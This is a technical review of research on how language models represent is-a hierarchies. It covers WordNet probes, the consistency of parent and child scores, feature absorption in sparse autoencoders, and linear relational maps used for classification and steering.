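Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, returned to WordNet with a stricter test than the one on BERT. They used 35,352 nouns and no verbs, precisely because a probe can gain a high score by separating parts of speech. They chose words to limit ambiguity and presented them without a sentence. One fifth of each category went into the test set. The probe had 200 dimensions, and these are its correlations with WordNet distance at each model's best layer:

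| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.12 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.17 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.22 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.27 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.42 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 (speech), trained on English | 0.15 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 (speech), trained on French | 0.13 |

Even the larger Llama models reach only about half the correlation that Limisiewicz and Mareček found in the much older BERT, probably because the tests differed. BERT's probe ranked the few distances within a sentence, and its test included verbs and words the probe had already seen. The Llama probe had to place tens of thousands of nouns. Its training and test nouns still shared some words through multiword names, as with "dog" and "hunting dog". That overlap explains much of the speech results, since a speech model trained on French scores almost as well on English nouns as one trained on English.

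The target distances, which count the links on the path between two synsets, are also debatable, as Orhan and colleagues acknowledge. In the full WordNet graph, wolf is seven steps from animal going straight up, but only four if the path goes down from canine to dog and then up through domestic animal. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* avoids such shortcuts by keeping only one parent for each synset, the one farthest from the root. The same activations could therefore get a different score depending on how distance in WordNet is measured.

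Orhan and colleagues ran the probe on copies of the models saved at different points in training to find out when the structure appears. In a speech model with 94 million parameters, the distances between speech sounds became readable first, then WordNet distances became partly readable, and finally grammatical distances emerged. Each stage took roughly ten times as much data as the one before. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) notes that an earlier study by Khorrami and colleagues also found sounds before words, with some overlap between the two. Children also learn to distinguish sounds before words, but from far less input. The speech model's sound structure emerged after about a billion words, counting repetitions, while a child hears about ten million in the first year. Across the speech and text models, the paper estimates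 that models need 100 to 10,000 times as much input as children.

It is unclear where word meaning falls in this sequence, because the speech model's WordNet score comes mostly from how words sound. The text model's WordNet score rose more slowly at first but went much higher. Orhan and colleagues leave open whether word meaning or grammar comes first.

They also tested a prediction from simpler networks, that broad categories should emerge before narrow ones. The prediction failed, since the main groups of mammals, such as primates and rodents, did not separate earlier than dogs and cats did within the carnivores. This analysis also appears to use the speech model, so it provides little evidence about the order in text models.

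*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise timing for text models, using category membership instead of distance. For each of 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, the researchers trained a linear probe on Pythia's unembedding vectors to separate members from other words. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy, with members and non-members weighted equally, rose from 0.50 before training to 0.87 at the end. All 35 categories became readable by step 1,000 of 143,000, after about two billion tokens. The threshold for counting a category as readable was low, since an accuracy of 0.55 could be enough, but 33 of the categories also made their largest gains between steps 128 and 1,000.

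From step 512 onward, the median was higher than that of a control probe given only properties such as a token's frequency and length. When He and colleagues kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" on the same side of the split, the final median fell only to 0.84.

The categories may be readable from activations even earlier. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe on the final activations could classify a sentence's subject as singular or plural almost perfectly by training step 512, while the model's choice between verb forms was still at chance. The unembedding vectors could not yet turn the information in the activations into the right output. The measured time at which a model "learns" a hierarchy therefore depends on which vectors the experimenter probes.

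### Depth, distance and category membership

If a probe recovered depth and distance exactly, it would answer every is-a question. In a tree, y is an ancestor of x exactly when

distance(x, y) = depth(x) − depth(y).

In the four-concept example, the distance between animal and dog is 2 and their depths also differ by 2, so animal is an ancestor of dog. Cat is also two steps from dog, but at the same depth. Distance alone does not distinguish these cases. It also does not show which of two words is more general, because it is the same in either order.

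Approximate depths and distances are much less useful than exact ones. If the example also includes bird as a second child of animal, its distance from dog is 3 and their depths differ by 1. The gap of 2 between those values is the only evidence that a dog is not a bird, so errors that add up to more than one step can reverse the result. A correlation of 0.42 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in distance, which leaves far too much error for this test.

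A probe can also reach a moderate correlation without capturing individual links. Most pairs of nouns are far apart in WordNet, so placing animals near animals and tools near tools raises the correlation a good deal. When Orhan and colleagues limited their probe to two dimensions, it positioned the largest categories well but not the smaller ones or the exact links. A depth probe can succeed even more easily, because it may respond to how general or frequent a word is. It could correctly place "poodle" far below the root without connecting it to "dog".

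Conversely, probes can detect category membership even when the distance fit is poor. Pythia-160M has a distance correlation of only 0.17, yet probes on its unembedding vectors identify members of the 35 categories with a median accuracy of 0.87. Although the two results come from different vectors and word lists, they show that the two measures can differ widely. However, the 35 categories are separate, so these probes cannot be used to test whether a poodle's scores for "dog" and "animal" come in the right order.

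## Do probe scores keep the order of the hierarchy?

Suppose one probe gives "poodle" a 95% chance of being a dog, and another gives it a 93% chance of being an animal. Both probes classify the word correctly, but their scores contradict the hierarchy. Every dog is an animal, so the probability for "animal" should be at least as high as the one for "dog". Researchers have studied similar questions, but no one seems to have counted such contradictions between probes on a language model's activations.

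### Three claims called monotonicity

The word "monotonicity" can refer to three different claims about probes and hierarchies:

| Claim | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score order | One item's scores on a parent concept and its child | "Poodle" scores at least as high on animal as on dog |
| Accuracy by level | Probes for concepts at different depths | Probes become steadily less accurate from animal down to poodle |
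| Similarity by distance | Concepts separated by different numbers of steps | Dog is closer to canine than to mammal, and closer to mammal than to animal |

Of these claims, only score order follows from the meaning of "is a". Narrow categories may well be easier to recognize than broad ones, and similarity need not fall evenly with each step. The claims are also independent. The two probes above have perfect accuracy on "poodle" and still break the score order. The decline with distance that Cao and colleagues found in Llama relates to the claim about similarity, and the accuracy by depth that Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto measured relates to the claim about levels.

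Accuracy need not change steadily with level either. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions about plant taxonomy. They counted a model as correct on a starting name only if it got every level above that name right. The language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a system for text and images, was correct on 99.9% of names at the second level of the taxonomy. For names at the third to sixth levels, the figures were 66.0%, 79.8%, 60.1% and 64.2%. The figures rise twice, even though longer paths leave more room for error. The names probably matter too, since each starting level uses a different set.

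### Why probabilities must keep the order

An animal is either a dog or some other animal, so for any word in any context

P(animal) = P(dog) + P(animal but not dog).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(animal) is at least as large as P(dog). In *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020) state the same rule for classifiers, that on every input the score for a class must not exceed the score for any class above it. They call a breach a hierarchy violation. The rule keeps decisions consistent at every threshold. Without it, a classifier could score dog at 0.95 and animal at 0.93, and a monitor that flags anything above 0.94 would report a dog but no animal.

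Part-whole relations do not impose this order on category probes, because a wheel is not a kind of car. Probes for "is part of a wing" and "is part of a bird" need not follow it either, because something can be part of an aircraft's wing without being part of a bird.

### Why separately trained probes can break it

Researchers usually train each probe on its own labels, without comparing the dog probe with the animal probe. *Multilingual hierarchical classification of job advertisements for job vacancy statistics* (2024) notes that training each class separately does not guarantee scores that fit the hierarchy.

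Even ideal probes can break the order if the proportion of members in their training sets differs from that in the original collection. Suppose 10% of the words in a collection are animals and 1% are dogs, but the researcher trains each probe on equal numbers of members and non-members. Balancing multiplies the odds that an ideal probe outputs by 9 for animal and by 99 for dog. If an ambiguous word has a true probability of 30% for animal and 20% for dog, the probes will output 0.79 for animal and 0.96 for dog, so the sampling alone reverses the order.

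When a child's score exceeds its parent's, one can lower the child's score to the parent's or raise the parent's to the child's. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz build the second repair into a neural network, which gives every class the highest score among the class and its subclasses. The study of job advertisements describes a "bottom-up" alternative that trains a classifier only on the most specific classes and adds up their probabilities to get those of the broader ones. These methods make sense for a working monitor, but a test of what a language model has learned has to use the unrepaired scores, because the methods would enforce the order even on random vectors.

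### Where two linear probes must conflict

A linear probe accepts every activation in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The child probe accepts an activation h when u·h + a > 0, and the parent probe accepts it when v·h + b > 0. The parent's half-space can contain the child's only if u and v point in the same direction.

To prove this, take v and remove the part of it that lies along u:

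d = v − (v·u / ‖u‖²) u.

If d is not zero, it is perpendicular to u, and v·d = ‖d‖² is positive. Subtracting larger and larger multiples of d from any activation that the child probe accepts leaves the child's score unchanged, because u·d = 0, but lowers the parent's score without limit. Eventually the parent probe rejects the activation while the child probe still accepts it. If d is zero, u and v lie on one line. If they point in opposite directions, moving far enough along u again gives an activation that the child probe accepts and the parent probe rejects. The only remaining possibility is that u and v point in the same direction.

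A branching hierarchy cannot meet this condition. If the half-spaces for dog and cat both lay inside the one for mammal, the dog and cat probes would both point in the same direction as the mammal probe. Either the dog half-space would then contain the cat half-space or the reverse, which would make every cat a dog or every dog a cat.

Keeping the order of the scores, and not just the verdicts, is harder still. The child scores higher than the parent wherever

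(u − v)·h + (a − b) > 0.

If u and v differ, this region is a half-space, so it is never empty. The two probes can then keep the order only if no activation that actually occurs lies in this region.

The made-up animal probe from the introduction had weights (2, −1) and a constant of −1. A dog probe could have weights (3, −1) and a constant of −3.5. Its score is higher than the animal score when the first number of the activation exceeds 2.5. The activations for poodle, dog, car and wheel have first numbers between 0.2 and 2.0, so the animal score is higher for all four words, as the hierarchy requires. But steering can produce activations that ordinary text never does. Adding 1 to the first number for "poodle" raises its dog score to 5.0 and its animal score to only 4.5, which reverses the order.

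### Counting violations

Suppose four probes give these invented outputs for the word "poodle":

| Concept | Output |
|---|---|
| animal | 0.93 |
| mammal | 0.88 |
| dog | 0.95 |
| poodle | 0.90 |

Animal scores higher than mammal, and dog higher than poodle, as they should. Mammal scores lower than dog, so one of the three adjacent pairs violates the order. Over many items, the violation rate is

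violation rate = (item–parent–child combinations in which the child scores higher) / (all such combinations).

The violation rate depends on which pairs the researcher counts. Counting only adjacent pairs gives 33%. If each concept is instead paired with all its ancestors, the same four outputs contain six pairs and three violations, because dog also scores higher than animal and poodle scores higher than mammal. The rate is then 50%, so a study has to specify which pairs it counts.

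Useless probes can also produce a low violation rate. If the vectors are random, the best prediction a probe can make for a new word is the concept's share of the training data. If 10% of the training words are animals and 1% are dogs, every new word gets 0.10 for animal and 0.01 for dog, and the violation rate is zero. The rate is therefore informative only alongside accuracy. It is most informative for members of the child concept, such as poodles for the pair dog–animal. For a cat, a low score from the dog probe is nearly enough to keep the order.

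The size of the violations also matters. In the example, the single adjacent violation is 0.07. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) ran a related test on statements instead of categories. They trained calibrated probes on the activations of 12 language models and compared the probability of a statement P with that of "Given x, P". In the three-valued logic they use, the conditional can be true only when P is true, so its probability of being true must not exceed P's. The probes rarely met this and the other constraints exactly, but the median correction they needed was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. If probes for categories behave similarly, a violation rate on its own would make them look worse than they are.

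### Making scores comparable across levels

Raw scores can reverse the order even when a model represents the hierarchy perfectly. In the geometry that Park and colleagues propose, a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular addition. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure and writes each child's vector as v + αr, where v is the parent's vector, r is perpendicular to v, and both have length 1. The child's vector has squared length 1 + α², so it is always longer than its parent's, and each further level adds more length.

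In this made-up chain every addition has length 1, and the item has the same vector as the concept "poodle":

| Concept | Vector | Length | Product with the item | Product ÷ squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| mammal | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
| dog | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1.73 | 3 | 1 |
| poodle | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.00 | 4 | 1 |

The raw products rise with depth, which reverses the order of the hierarchy. A researcher who treated them as probe strength would conclude that the model represents "dog" three times as strongly as "animal". Dividing by the length, as a margin or a cosine does, only slows the rise. Dividing by the squared length makes the scores equal, which satisfies the order.

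Trained probes have no such simple correction, because their weights also depend on the training data and settings. The usual solution is to calibrate each probe by fitting a curve, on a separate set of words, that turns its raw scores into probabilities, so that about 90% of the words with an output of 0.9 belong to the concept. The sampling problem returns unless all concepts use the same set of words, with members in their natural proportions.

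Calibrated probes can still violate the order. An animal probe that outputs 0.10 for every word is perfectly calibrated if 10% of the words are animals. But a good dog probe will score nearly every dog above 0.10, and each of those scores violates the order. These violations show that the dog probe uses information in the activations that the animal probe does not.

### Concepts as combinations of attributes

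The half-space proof applies to concepts with a single boundary. A region with several boundaries can lie inside a half-space. In a plane, for example, the quarter where both coordinates are positive lies inside the half where the first is positive. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Bo Xiong uses this fact to describe a hierarchy. Xiong starts from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that defines a concept by a set of objects and the attributes they all share. In Xiong's example, a bird can fly, has feathers and lays eggs, and an eagle can also hunt.

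Each attribute m has a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m, and an object with vector x has the attribute when x·d_m ≥ τ_m. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Adding an attribute never enlarges the region, so "eagle", which has all the attributes of "bird" and more, lies inside "bird" by construction. Siblings are no longer a problem, because each can add a different attribute to those of the parent.

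Xiong proves that these thresholds always produce a complete lattice, a structure in which any group of concepts has a closest common generalization and a closest common specialization. The theorem is not evidence about language models, because its proof turns the vectors into a table of which objects have which attributes and then applies a standard result that holds for every such table, including one made from random vectors.

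The evidence comes from experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B in five WordNet domains, ranging from 1,009 events to 7,704 plants. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, proposed between 60 and 184 attributes per domain and labeled every object for each one. Xiong averaged the final activations over the tokens of each name and then over an object's synonyms. For each attribute, a linear method found the direction that best separated objects with the attribute from those without it. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, with ranges over the three models:

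| Domain | Attributes | Is-a order |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 81.8–83.2 | 72.1–77.1 |
| Plant | 81.7–83.2 | 57.1–71.4 |
| Food | 78.2–80.1 | 62.0–75.6 |
| Event | 69.7–71.5 | 61.8–68.3 |
| Cognition | 74.1–75.4 | 61.1–69.6 |

Random directions scored 45–50 for attributes and 33–51 for is-a order. The attribute results show that directions fitted to some objects carry over to others. Attribute scores are higher for the three concrete domains than for the two abstract ones in every model. Xiong's explanation is that physical things have perceptible features, but GPT-4o's labels may also be less reliable for abstract concepts. The pattern is weaker for is-a order. Mistral scored lower on plants (57.1) than on either abstract domain, and about the same on food (62.0) as on events (61.8).

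GPT-4o's labeling affects more than the attribute scores. If it labeled eagles as feathered because eagles are birds, its labels already contain part of the hierarchy, and the directions trained on them can reflect that part too. The answers for is-a order come from WordNet, not GPT-4o, but the names in WordNet overlap. For example, "German shepherd dog" is one of the synonyms that contribute to the vector for German shepherd, so this vector partly reflects the word "dog".

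### What the inclusion score measures

To decide whether concept A is a kind of concept B, Xiong computes each concept's projection on every attribute direction and scales the resulting profile, π, to length 1. The inclusion score is

Inclusion(A in B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) · σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)),

where both sums run over the attributes, σ is the sigmoid and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ). The score is an average of how strongly A has each attribute, with more weight on the attributes that are prominent in B. Take two attributes, flying and hunting, with a profile of (1, 0) for bird and (0.71, 0.71) for eagle. The score for "an eagle is a bird" is 0.67, and for "a bird is an eagle" 0.62, so the direction comes out right.

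With many attributes, the formula depends much less on how well the two concepts match. The animal domain has 100 attributes, so a typical entry in a profile is about 0.1 in size. For such small entries, the score is approximately

0.5 + 0.25 × (0.69·S_A + 0.5·cos(A, B)) / (69 + 0.5·S_B),

where S_A and S_B are the sums of the entries in the two profiles. Only the cosine depends on the two concepts together, and it is the same in both orders. It can move the score by at most 0.002, whereas a value of 4 for S_A moves it by 0.01. As the formula stands, then, the direction comes from a property of each concept alone, roughly how many attributes it has on balance. This resembles the slot problem of linear relation classifiers, and it makes the choice of false pairs important. Reversed pairs such as "a dog is a poodle" would be easy for such a score, while mismatched pairs such as "a poodle is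 a bird" would be hard. Xiong does not describe the false pairs in the test.

Xiong's method can also combine two concepts into their "meet", which should contain only things that belong to both. For cat and lion, the highest-ranked terms include kitten, tiger and leopard, which are similar to both concepts, but none is a lion. The inclusion score is therefore indirect evidence about score order. It compares two concepts' attributes, while score order concerns one item's scores on two probes.

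### One probe for each level

Tan and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They used the language model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a six-level taxonomy of 4,271 plant species. At each layer, they averaged the activations of the prompt's tokens and trained one linear classifier per taxonomy level on 2,508 species. They tested the classifiers on the other 1,763 and counted a species as consistent if every classifier picked the correct label.

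In the deeper layers, nearly all species were consistent, even when the prompt contained only the species name. But on the multiple-choice questions, the language model got the whole path right for 64% of the plants. The activations apparently contain taxonomic information that the model does not fully use in its answers.

Probe scores can violate the hierarchy even when the predicted labels form a consistent path. For example, one classifier might give the order Rosales a probability of 0.60 while another gives the genus *Rosa* 0.80. Both labels may be correct, but every *Rosa* belongs to Rosales, so *Rosa* should not have the higher probability. Tan and colleagues counted correct labels and did not compare the probabilities.

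Lexical overlap may also have made their test easy. In the paper's example prompt, the species is *Panthera leo* and the correct genus is *Panthera*. If the plants had scientific names too, a classifier could recognize the genus from the first word and recall its family from other species in the training set. The training and test sets shared all the higher categories, so this shortcut would have worked at every level.

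Tan and colleagues tested Gemma-2B, the main model in Park and colleagues' work on perpendicular category vectors, and it got the full path through the hierarchy right for only 1.1% of animals. Some of these failures may reflect trouble with multiple-choice questions, since the instruction-tuned version reached 16.7%. Still, a tidy geometry in the unembedding vectors does not guarantee consistent answers.

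### Related measures of consistency

The most explicit count of parent-child conflicts comes from image models. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied classifiers that first score an image on readable concepts, such as "school" and "building", and then predict its label from those scores. Whenever a child concept was active, they checked whether its parent was active too:

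consistency = 1 − (active children with an inactive parent) / (all active children).

Their method places concepts in hyperbolic space, a curved space with exponentially more room farther from the center. Each concept has a cone and is active when the image falls inside it or close enough to it. Specific concepts have narrower cones, so this method also calibrates across levels, dividing an image's angle from the cone's axis by the cone's width before comparing concepts. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, consistency was 0.84 at the loosest setting, compared with 0.63 for a baseline that used ordinary cosines. At the strictest setting, the figures were 0.17 and 0.08.

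A consistency of 0.17 means that 83% of the active children had an inactive parent, although Uyterlinde and colleagues describe their activations as "hierarchically consistent by construction". The geometry helps preserve the order but doesn't guarantee it. Part of the drop in consistency is unavoidable, because a strict setting leaves fewer concepts active, including fewer parents.

Porada, Suleman and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Event Plausibility with Consistent Conceptual Abstraction*, measured how a language model's plausibility scores change along WordNet's hypernym chains. They trained RoBERTa to judge the plausibility of events such as "the dentist breathes the helium". The trained model could accept "a person breathing" but reject "a dentist breathing". For every three successive levels, they checked whether the middle one had the highest or lowest score. It did in 51–52% of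 cases, only somewhat better than the 67% expected from random scores. Without this training, RoBERTa's rate was 65–70%, about the chance level.

However, plausibility can rise or fall as concepts become more general. A person can give birth but a man cannot, and a baby fits inside a shoebox but a person in general does not. Porada and colleagues expected plausibility to rise toward the most suitable level and then fall, as from "penguin flies" to "bird flies" to "animal flies". They correct the scores by giving each event the highest plausibility found among its more general versions. A specific event then scores at least as high as a general one, the reverse of the order that category membership requires.

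*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) tests whether a system's probabilities for mutually exclusive labels are consistent across a fixed hierarchy, but it examines the system's decisions rather than probes on its activations.

### Feature absorption

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features, can violate the order more severely. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on a specific case that it should cover. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that stops responding to "Lily" once another feature specializes in that name.

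This happens because these networks are trained to reconstruct the activation accurately with as few active features as possible. If "female name" and "Lily" are separate features, the network has to activate both to represent "Lily". If the "Lily" feature absorbs the female-name direction, that one feature is enough. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates this in a small artificial system where one feature can occur only when a more general feature does. The autoencoder learned a general feature that switched off whenever the specific one was present. Features that occurred independently did not switch off this way. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the training loss in this setup.

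Absorption is therefore weak evidence that the language model itself has lost the general concept. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a way to detect absorption with an ordinary linear probe. The test finds words for which the main feature for the first letter fails but the probe succeeds, then checks whether another active feature points in the probe's direction. When one does, the activation still contains the general information, but the autoencoder has moved it to a different feature. Training a linear probe separately creates no comparable pressure to leave gaps, because the probe's activation does not penalize the other probes.

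Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for almost the reverse outcome, in which a single parent feature replaces the features for its children. They calculate when this saves more than it costs. With k children present at once, separate child features reconstruct the activation perfectly at a cost of λk, where λ is the price of each active feature. The parent alone costs λ, plus an error of α²k for the missing details. The parent is the cheaper choice when

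λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1).

For α = 1, the penalty per active feature has to reach 2 when two children are present, but only 1.33 when four are. When only one child is present, using the parent feature never lowers the loss, since both options use one feature and only the child's is exact. So for a text about a single poodle, the penalty does not favor replacing "poodle" with "dog".

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this rule in autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M. For families of concepts from WordNet, they measured how much better the autoencoder's features matched the parent's direction than the children's. The parent's advantage was smaller where the estimated threshold was higher, as the theory predicts. On new families, the correlation between this advantage and the threshold was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, although the researchers used a different method to find a family's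 direction at each layer. Adding the parent's direction to the model's activations at layer 6 made the model favor words for the parent category more strongly. Adding a child's direction had the same median effect, so the experiment did not separate the general concept from the specific one.

### A direct test of score order

A direct test would need only existing methods. The researcher would choose several hundred chains from WordNet, keep one parent per concept, and use nouns whose sense is clear from the sentence. They would train a separate linear probe for each concept on one set of words, calibrate the probes on a second, and count violations on a third. No word could appear in more than one set, even inside a longer name such as "hunting dog". All probes would use the same words in their natural proportions, without any of the repairs.

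The main result would be the violation rate for adjacent pairs among members of the child concept. The researcher would report it for each layer and level, along with the size of the violations and the accuracy of both probes. Some violations will come from noise in training. To estimate how many, the researcher could train each probe several times on different samples of words and measure how much its output for the same word varies.

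Two controls would help interpret the violation rate. The first shuffles the animal scores among the dogs but leaves their dog scores in place. If the real scores produce fewer violations than the shuffled ones, the two probes respond to the same differences between individual dogs. The second replaces each parent with another concept at the same depth in the same domain, much as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* shuffles parents in a different test. With "bird" in place of "mammal", most dogs' scores should violate the order. If they don't, the low rate for the true parents reflects how general the concepts are rather than which concept lies above which.

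## Linear maps from a concept to its parent, and steering

A probe could recover the order of a hierarchy perfectly from information that the model never uses. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention. One family of methods approximates the model's own computation from "Tokyo" to "Japan" with a linear map, inverts the map to get a direction for "in Japan", and adds or subtracts that direction as the model runs. These edits often change the model's answers about a concept's parent, and sometimes about more distant ancestors, but the directions identify parents far more reliably than they steer the model.

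### A linear stand-in for part of the model

When a model completes "Tokyo is in the country of", the middle-layer activation for "Tokyo" (the subject) already contains much information about the city. The later layers nonlinearly transform this activation into a final one, from which the model predicts "Japan" (the object). In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked how well a linear map could replace this transformation.

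Their method is a tangent line in many dimensions. At s = 3, the function s² has the value 9 and the slope 6, so the line 6s − 9 approximates it nearby. At 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the function 9.61, but at 5 they give 21 and 25. In a language model, s is the subject's activation and F(s) the final activation. The slope becomes a table of derivatives, the Jacobian, which records how strongly each number in F(s) responds to each number in s. Hernandez and colleagues computed the Jacobian Jᵢ at eight example subjects and averaged the results:

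W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢ sᵢ)

F(s) ≈ βWs + b

The factor β corrects a slope that is otherwise too shallow. This map is called a linear relational embedding. Unlike a probe, it is not trained on labels, because W and b come from the model's own derivatives.

The map is faithful for a subject if it predicts the same next token as the full model. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of 47 relations. For companies and their CEOs, no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J named 69 of the CEOs correctly. A constant offset, s + b, did worse than the full map, which fits the failure of single offsets for is-a relations.

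### What a faithful map shows

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, applied the method to the BATS analogy pairs. The maps were faithful for 95% of word-form pairs such as singular and plural. For the other relations, which include is-a and part-whole, the figure was 61%, or 40% without the constant b.

Even a faithful map need not represent the relation it was fitted to. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each map to the subjects of every other relation. Several maps scored above 0.7 on relations they had not been fitted to. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as the country associated with a capital or a dish. By the same reasoning, a map from dog to mammal may extract the class of an animal without representing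 "is a" in general.

How well a map fits also depends heavily on the subject. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) measured what OLMo-3-7B was likely to produce after the neutral phrase "is known for". This measure uses no information about the relation, yet its correlation with faithfulness across 28 relations was 0.74. They also cite evidence that maps fit better when the subject and object often appear together in the training text. One relation that did better than predicted was between landmarks and their continents, which has only a handful of possible answers. Maps to concepts near the top of any hierarchy have the same advantage, so raw faithfulness is not comparable across levels.

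The Jacobian method can also miss linear relations. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) found some of these missed relations by training a linear probe to reproduce the model's answer probabilities. Their results varied with the model, the layer and the wording of the question.

### Running the map backwards

Steering requires the opposite map, from a parent to a direction among its children. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023) obtains it by inverting W. An ordinary inverse works badly because W shrinks most directions to almost nothing, so inverting it magnifies the noise in them. Suppose W multiplies the first number of an activation by 2 and the second by 0.01. If a parent's vector, after subtracting b, is (4, 0.1) and the 0.1 is noise, the full inverse gives (2, 10),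 which is mostly noise. A low-rank inverse keeps only the directions that W scales by the largest factors, here the first, and gives (2, 0).

The concept vector for parent o is then

v = average of W†(o − b), scaled to length 1,

where W† is the low-rank inverse and the average runs over example prompts with that parent. The vector has two uses. As a classifier, it assigns a child to the parent whose vector has the largest dot product with the child's activation. As a steering vector, it replaces one parent with another:

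h → h + c‖h‖(v_new − v_old),

where h is the activation of the child's last token and c sets the strength. Chanin and colleagues made this edit at every layer and counted it as successful if the new parent became more probable than the old one.

With Llama-2-7B on the relations dataset, their vectors correctly classified 81% of subjects and successfully steered 78%. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, reached 73% and 69%. Averaging the activations of each parent's children gave 70% and 55%. Performance peaked at a rank of about 200 out of 4,096. In GPT-J, the vectors' advantage over the support vector machine was statistically significant for steering but not for classification.

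The low-rank inverse probably gives better steering because it confines each vector to directions that affect the model's output. A classifier can use any direction that separates its examples, including ones that have no effect on the later layers.

### Five hierarchies

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, by Masaki Sakata and colleagues, extends the method to whole hierarchies in five domains: locations, persons, organizations, organisms and research topics. Typical chains are Tokyo–Japan–Eastern Asia–Asia and panther–Carnivora–mammal. Each concept has one parent, and the tests include only pairs that the model answers correctly. Sakata and colleagues fitted a separate map for each domain and level, using eight examples each, and tested it on held-out parts of the hierarchy. The maps generalize to these parts, but computing each parent's vector still requires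 activations for that parent.

The table gives accuracy / steering success, averaged over the five domains:

| Model | Inverted map | Support vector machine | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | .84 / .57 | .64 / .37 | .51 / .20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .75 / .56 | .55 / .35 | .40 / .16 |
| Qwen3 8B | .81 / .47 | .61 / .29 | .55 / .24 |
| Qwen3 14B | .74 / .35 | .58 / .23 | .46 / .31 |

The inverted map has the highest averages in every model. Its lead in accuracy may depend on the small training sets, since a classifier with 4,096 weights is hard to fit with only a few examples. Tan and colleagues' linear classifiers, which were trained on 2,508 plant species, did far better.

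As a control, Sakata and colleagues assigned every child in the test a wrong parent, and accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B fell from .75 to .007. This drop adds little evidence, because a method that always found the true parent would score zero on these labels. They did not refit the maps to the shuffled labels, so the control does not show how much the method could memorize. The steering control is more informative. Random vectors of the same length as the real edits succeeded in only 0.1% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B and at most 1.4% in any model, so the steering effect depends on the direction of the edit.

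However, the edits were imprecise. When applied to a child of a third parent, they turned 21% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers into wrong ones. The support vector machine's edits turned 19% wrong and were much less successful at steering.

Averaging did far less damage (6%), but it may also have made weaker edits. Chanin and colleagues scale all vectors to length 1, and averages of raw activations are usually very similar. If two such averages have a cosine of 0.9, their difference after scaling has length 0.45, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular vectors. If Sakata and colleagues scaled the averages in the same way, the same c would give a much smaller push. They chose c by how well the inverted map performed, so a higher c might narrow the gap between averaging and the inverted map somewhat.

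*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing directions at equal side effects. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer than the best probe direction to the difference between averages in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Neither concept is hierarchical, but the result is a reason not to dismiss averaging based on the table.

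### How many dimensions, and which ones

Accuracy and steering in Llama 3.1 8B both peaked when the inverse kept about 150 to 250 of the map's 4,096 dimensions. Sakata and colleagues take this as evidence that a low-dimensional subspace holds the hierarchy, but the rank is better understood as how much of the map is worth keeping before noise dominates. The top level of the organism hierarchy has only six parents, and their vectors span at most six dimensions whatever the rank of the map.

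Steering depended strongly on the domain. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when several domains or levels shared a map:

| Maps | Accuracy | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| One for everything | .66 | .36 |
| One per level | .69 | .38 |
| One per domain | .72 | .51 |
| One per domain and level | .75 | .56 |

For steering, having a separate map for each domain matters more than having one for each level. In all four models, splitting each domain's map further by level changed accuracy by at most .03, so a single map can map countries to regions and regions to continents almost as well as two maps can. The vectors still differ by level. Within a single branch, such as Asia, the two directions of greatest variation often separate concepts by level.

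When Sakata and colleagues fitted a map in one domain and used it in another, accuracy often stayed fairly high but steering dropped sharply, sometimes almost to zero. Part of the accuracy may remain because the parent vectors still come from the new domain's parents. If "panther" and "Carnivora" already have similar activations, even a map fitted to cities and countries may preserve enough of that similarity to match them. Changing the model's answer, however, requires the particular directions that its later layers use for animals.

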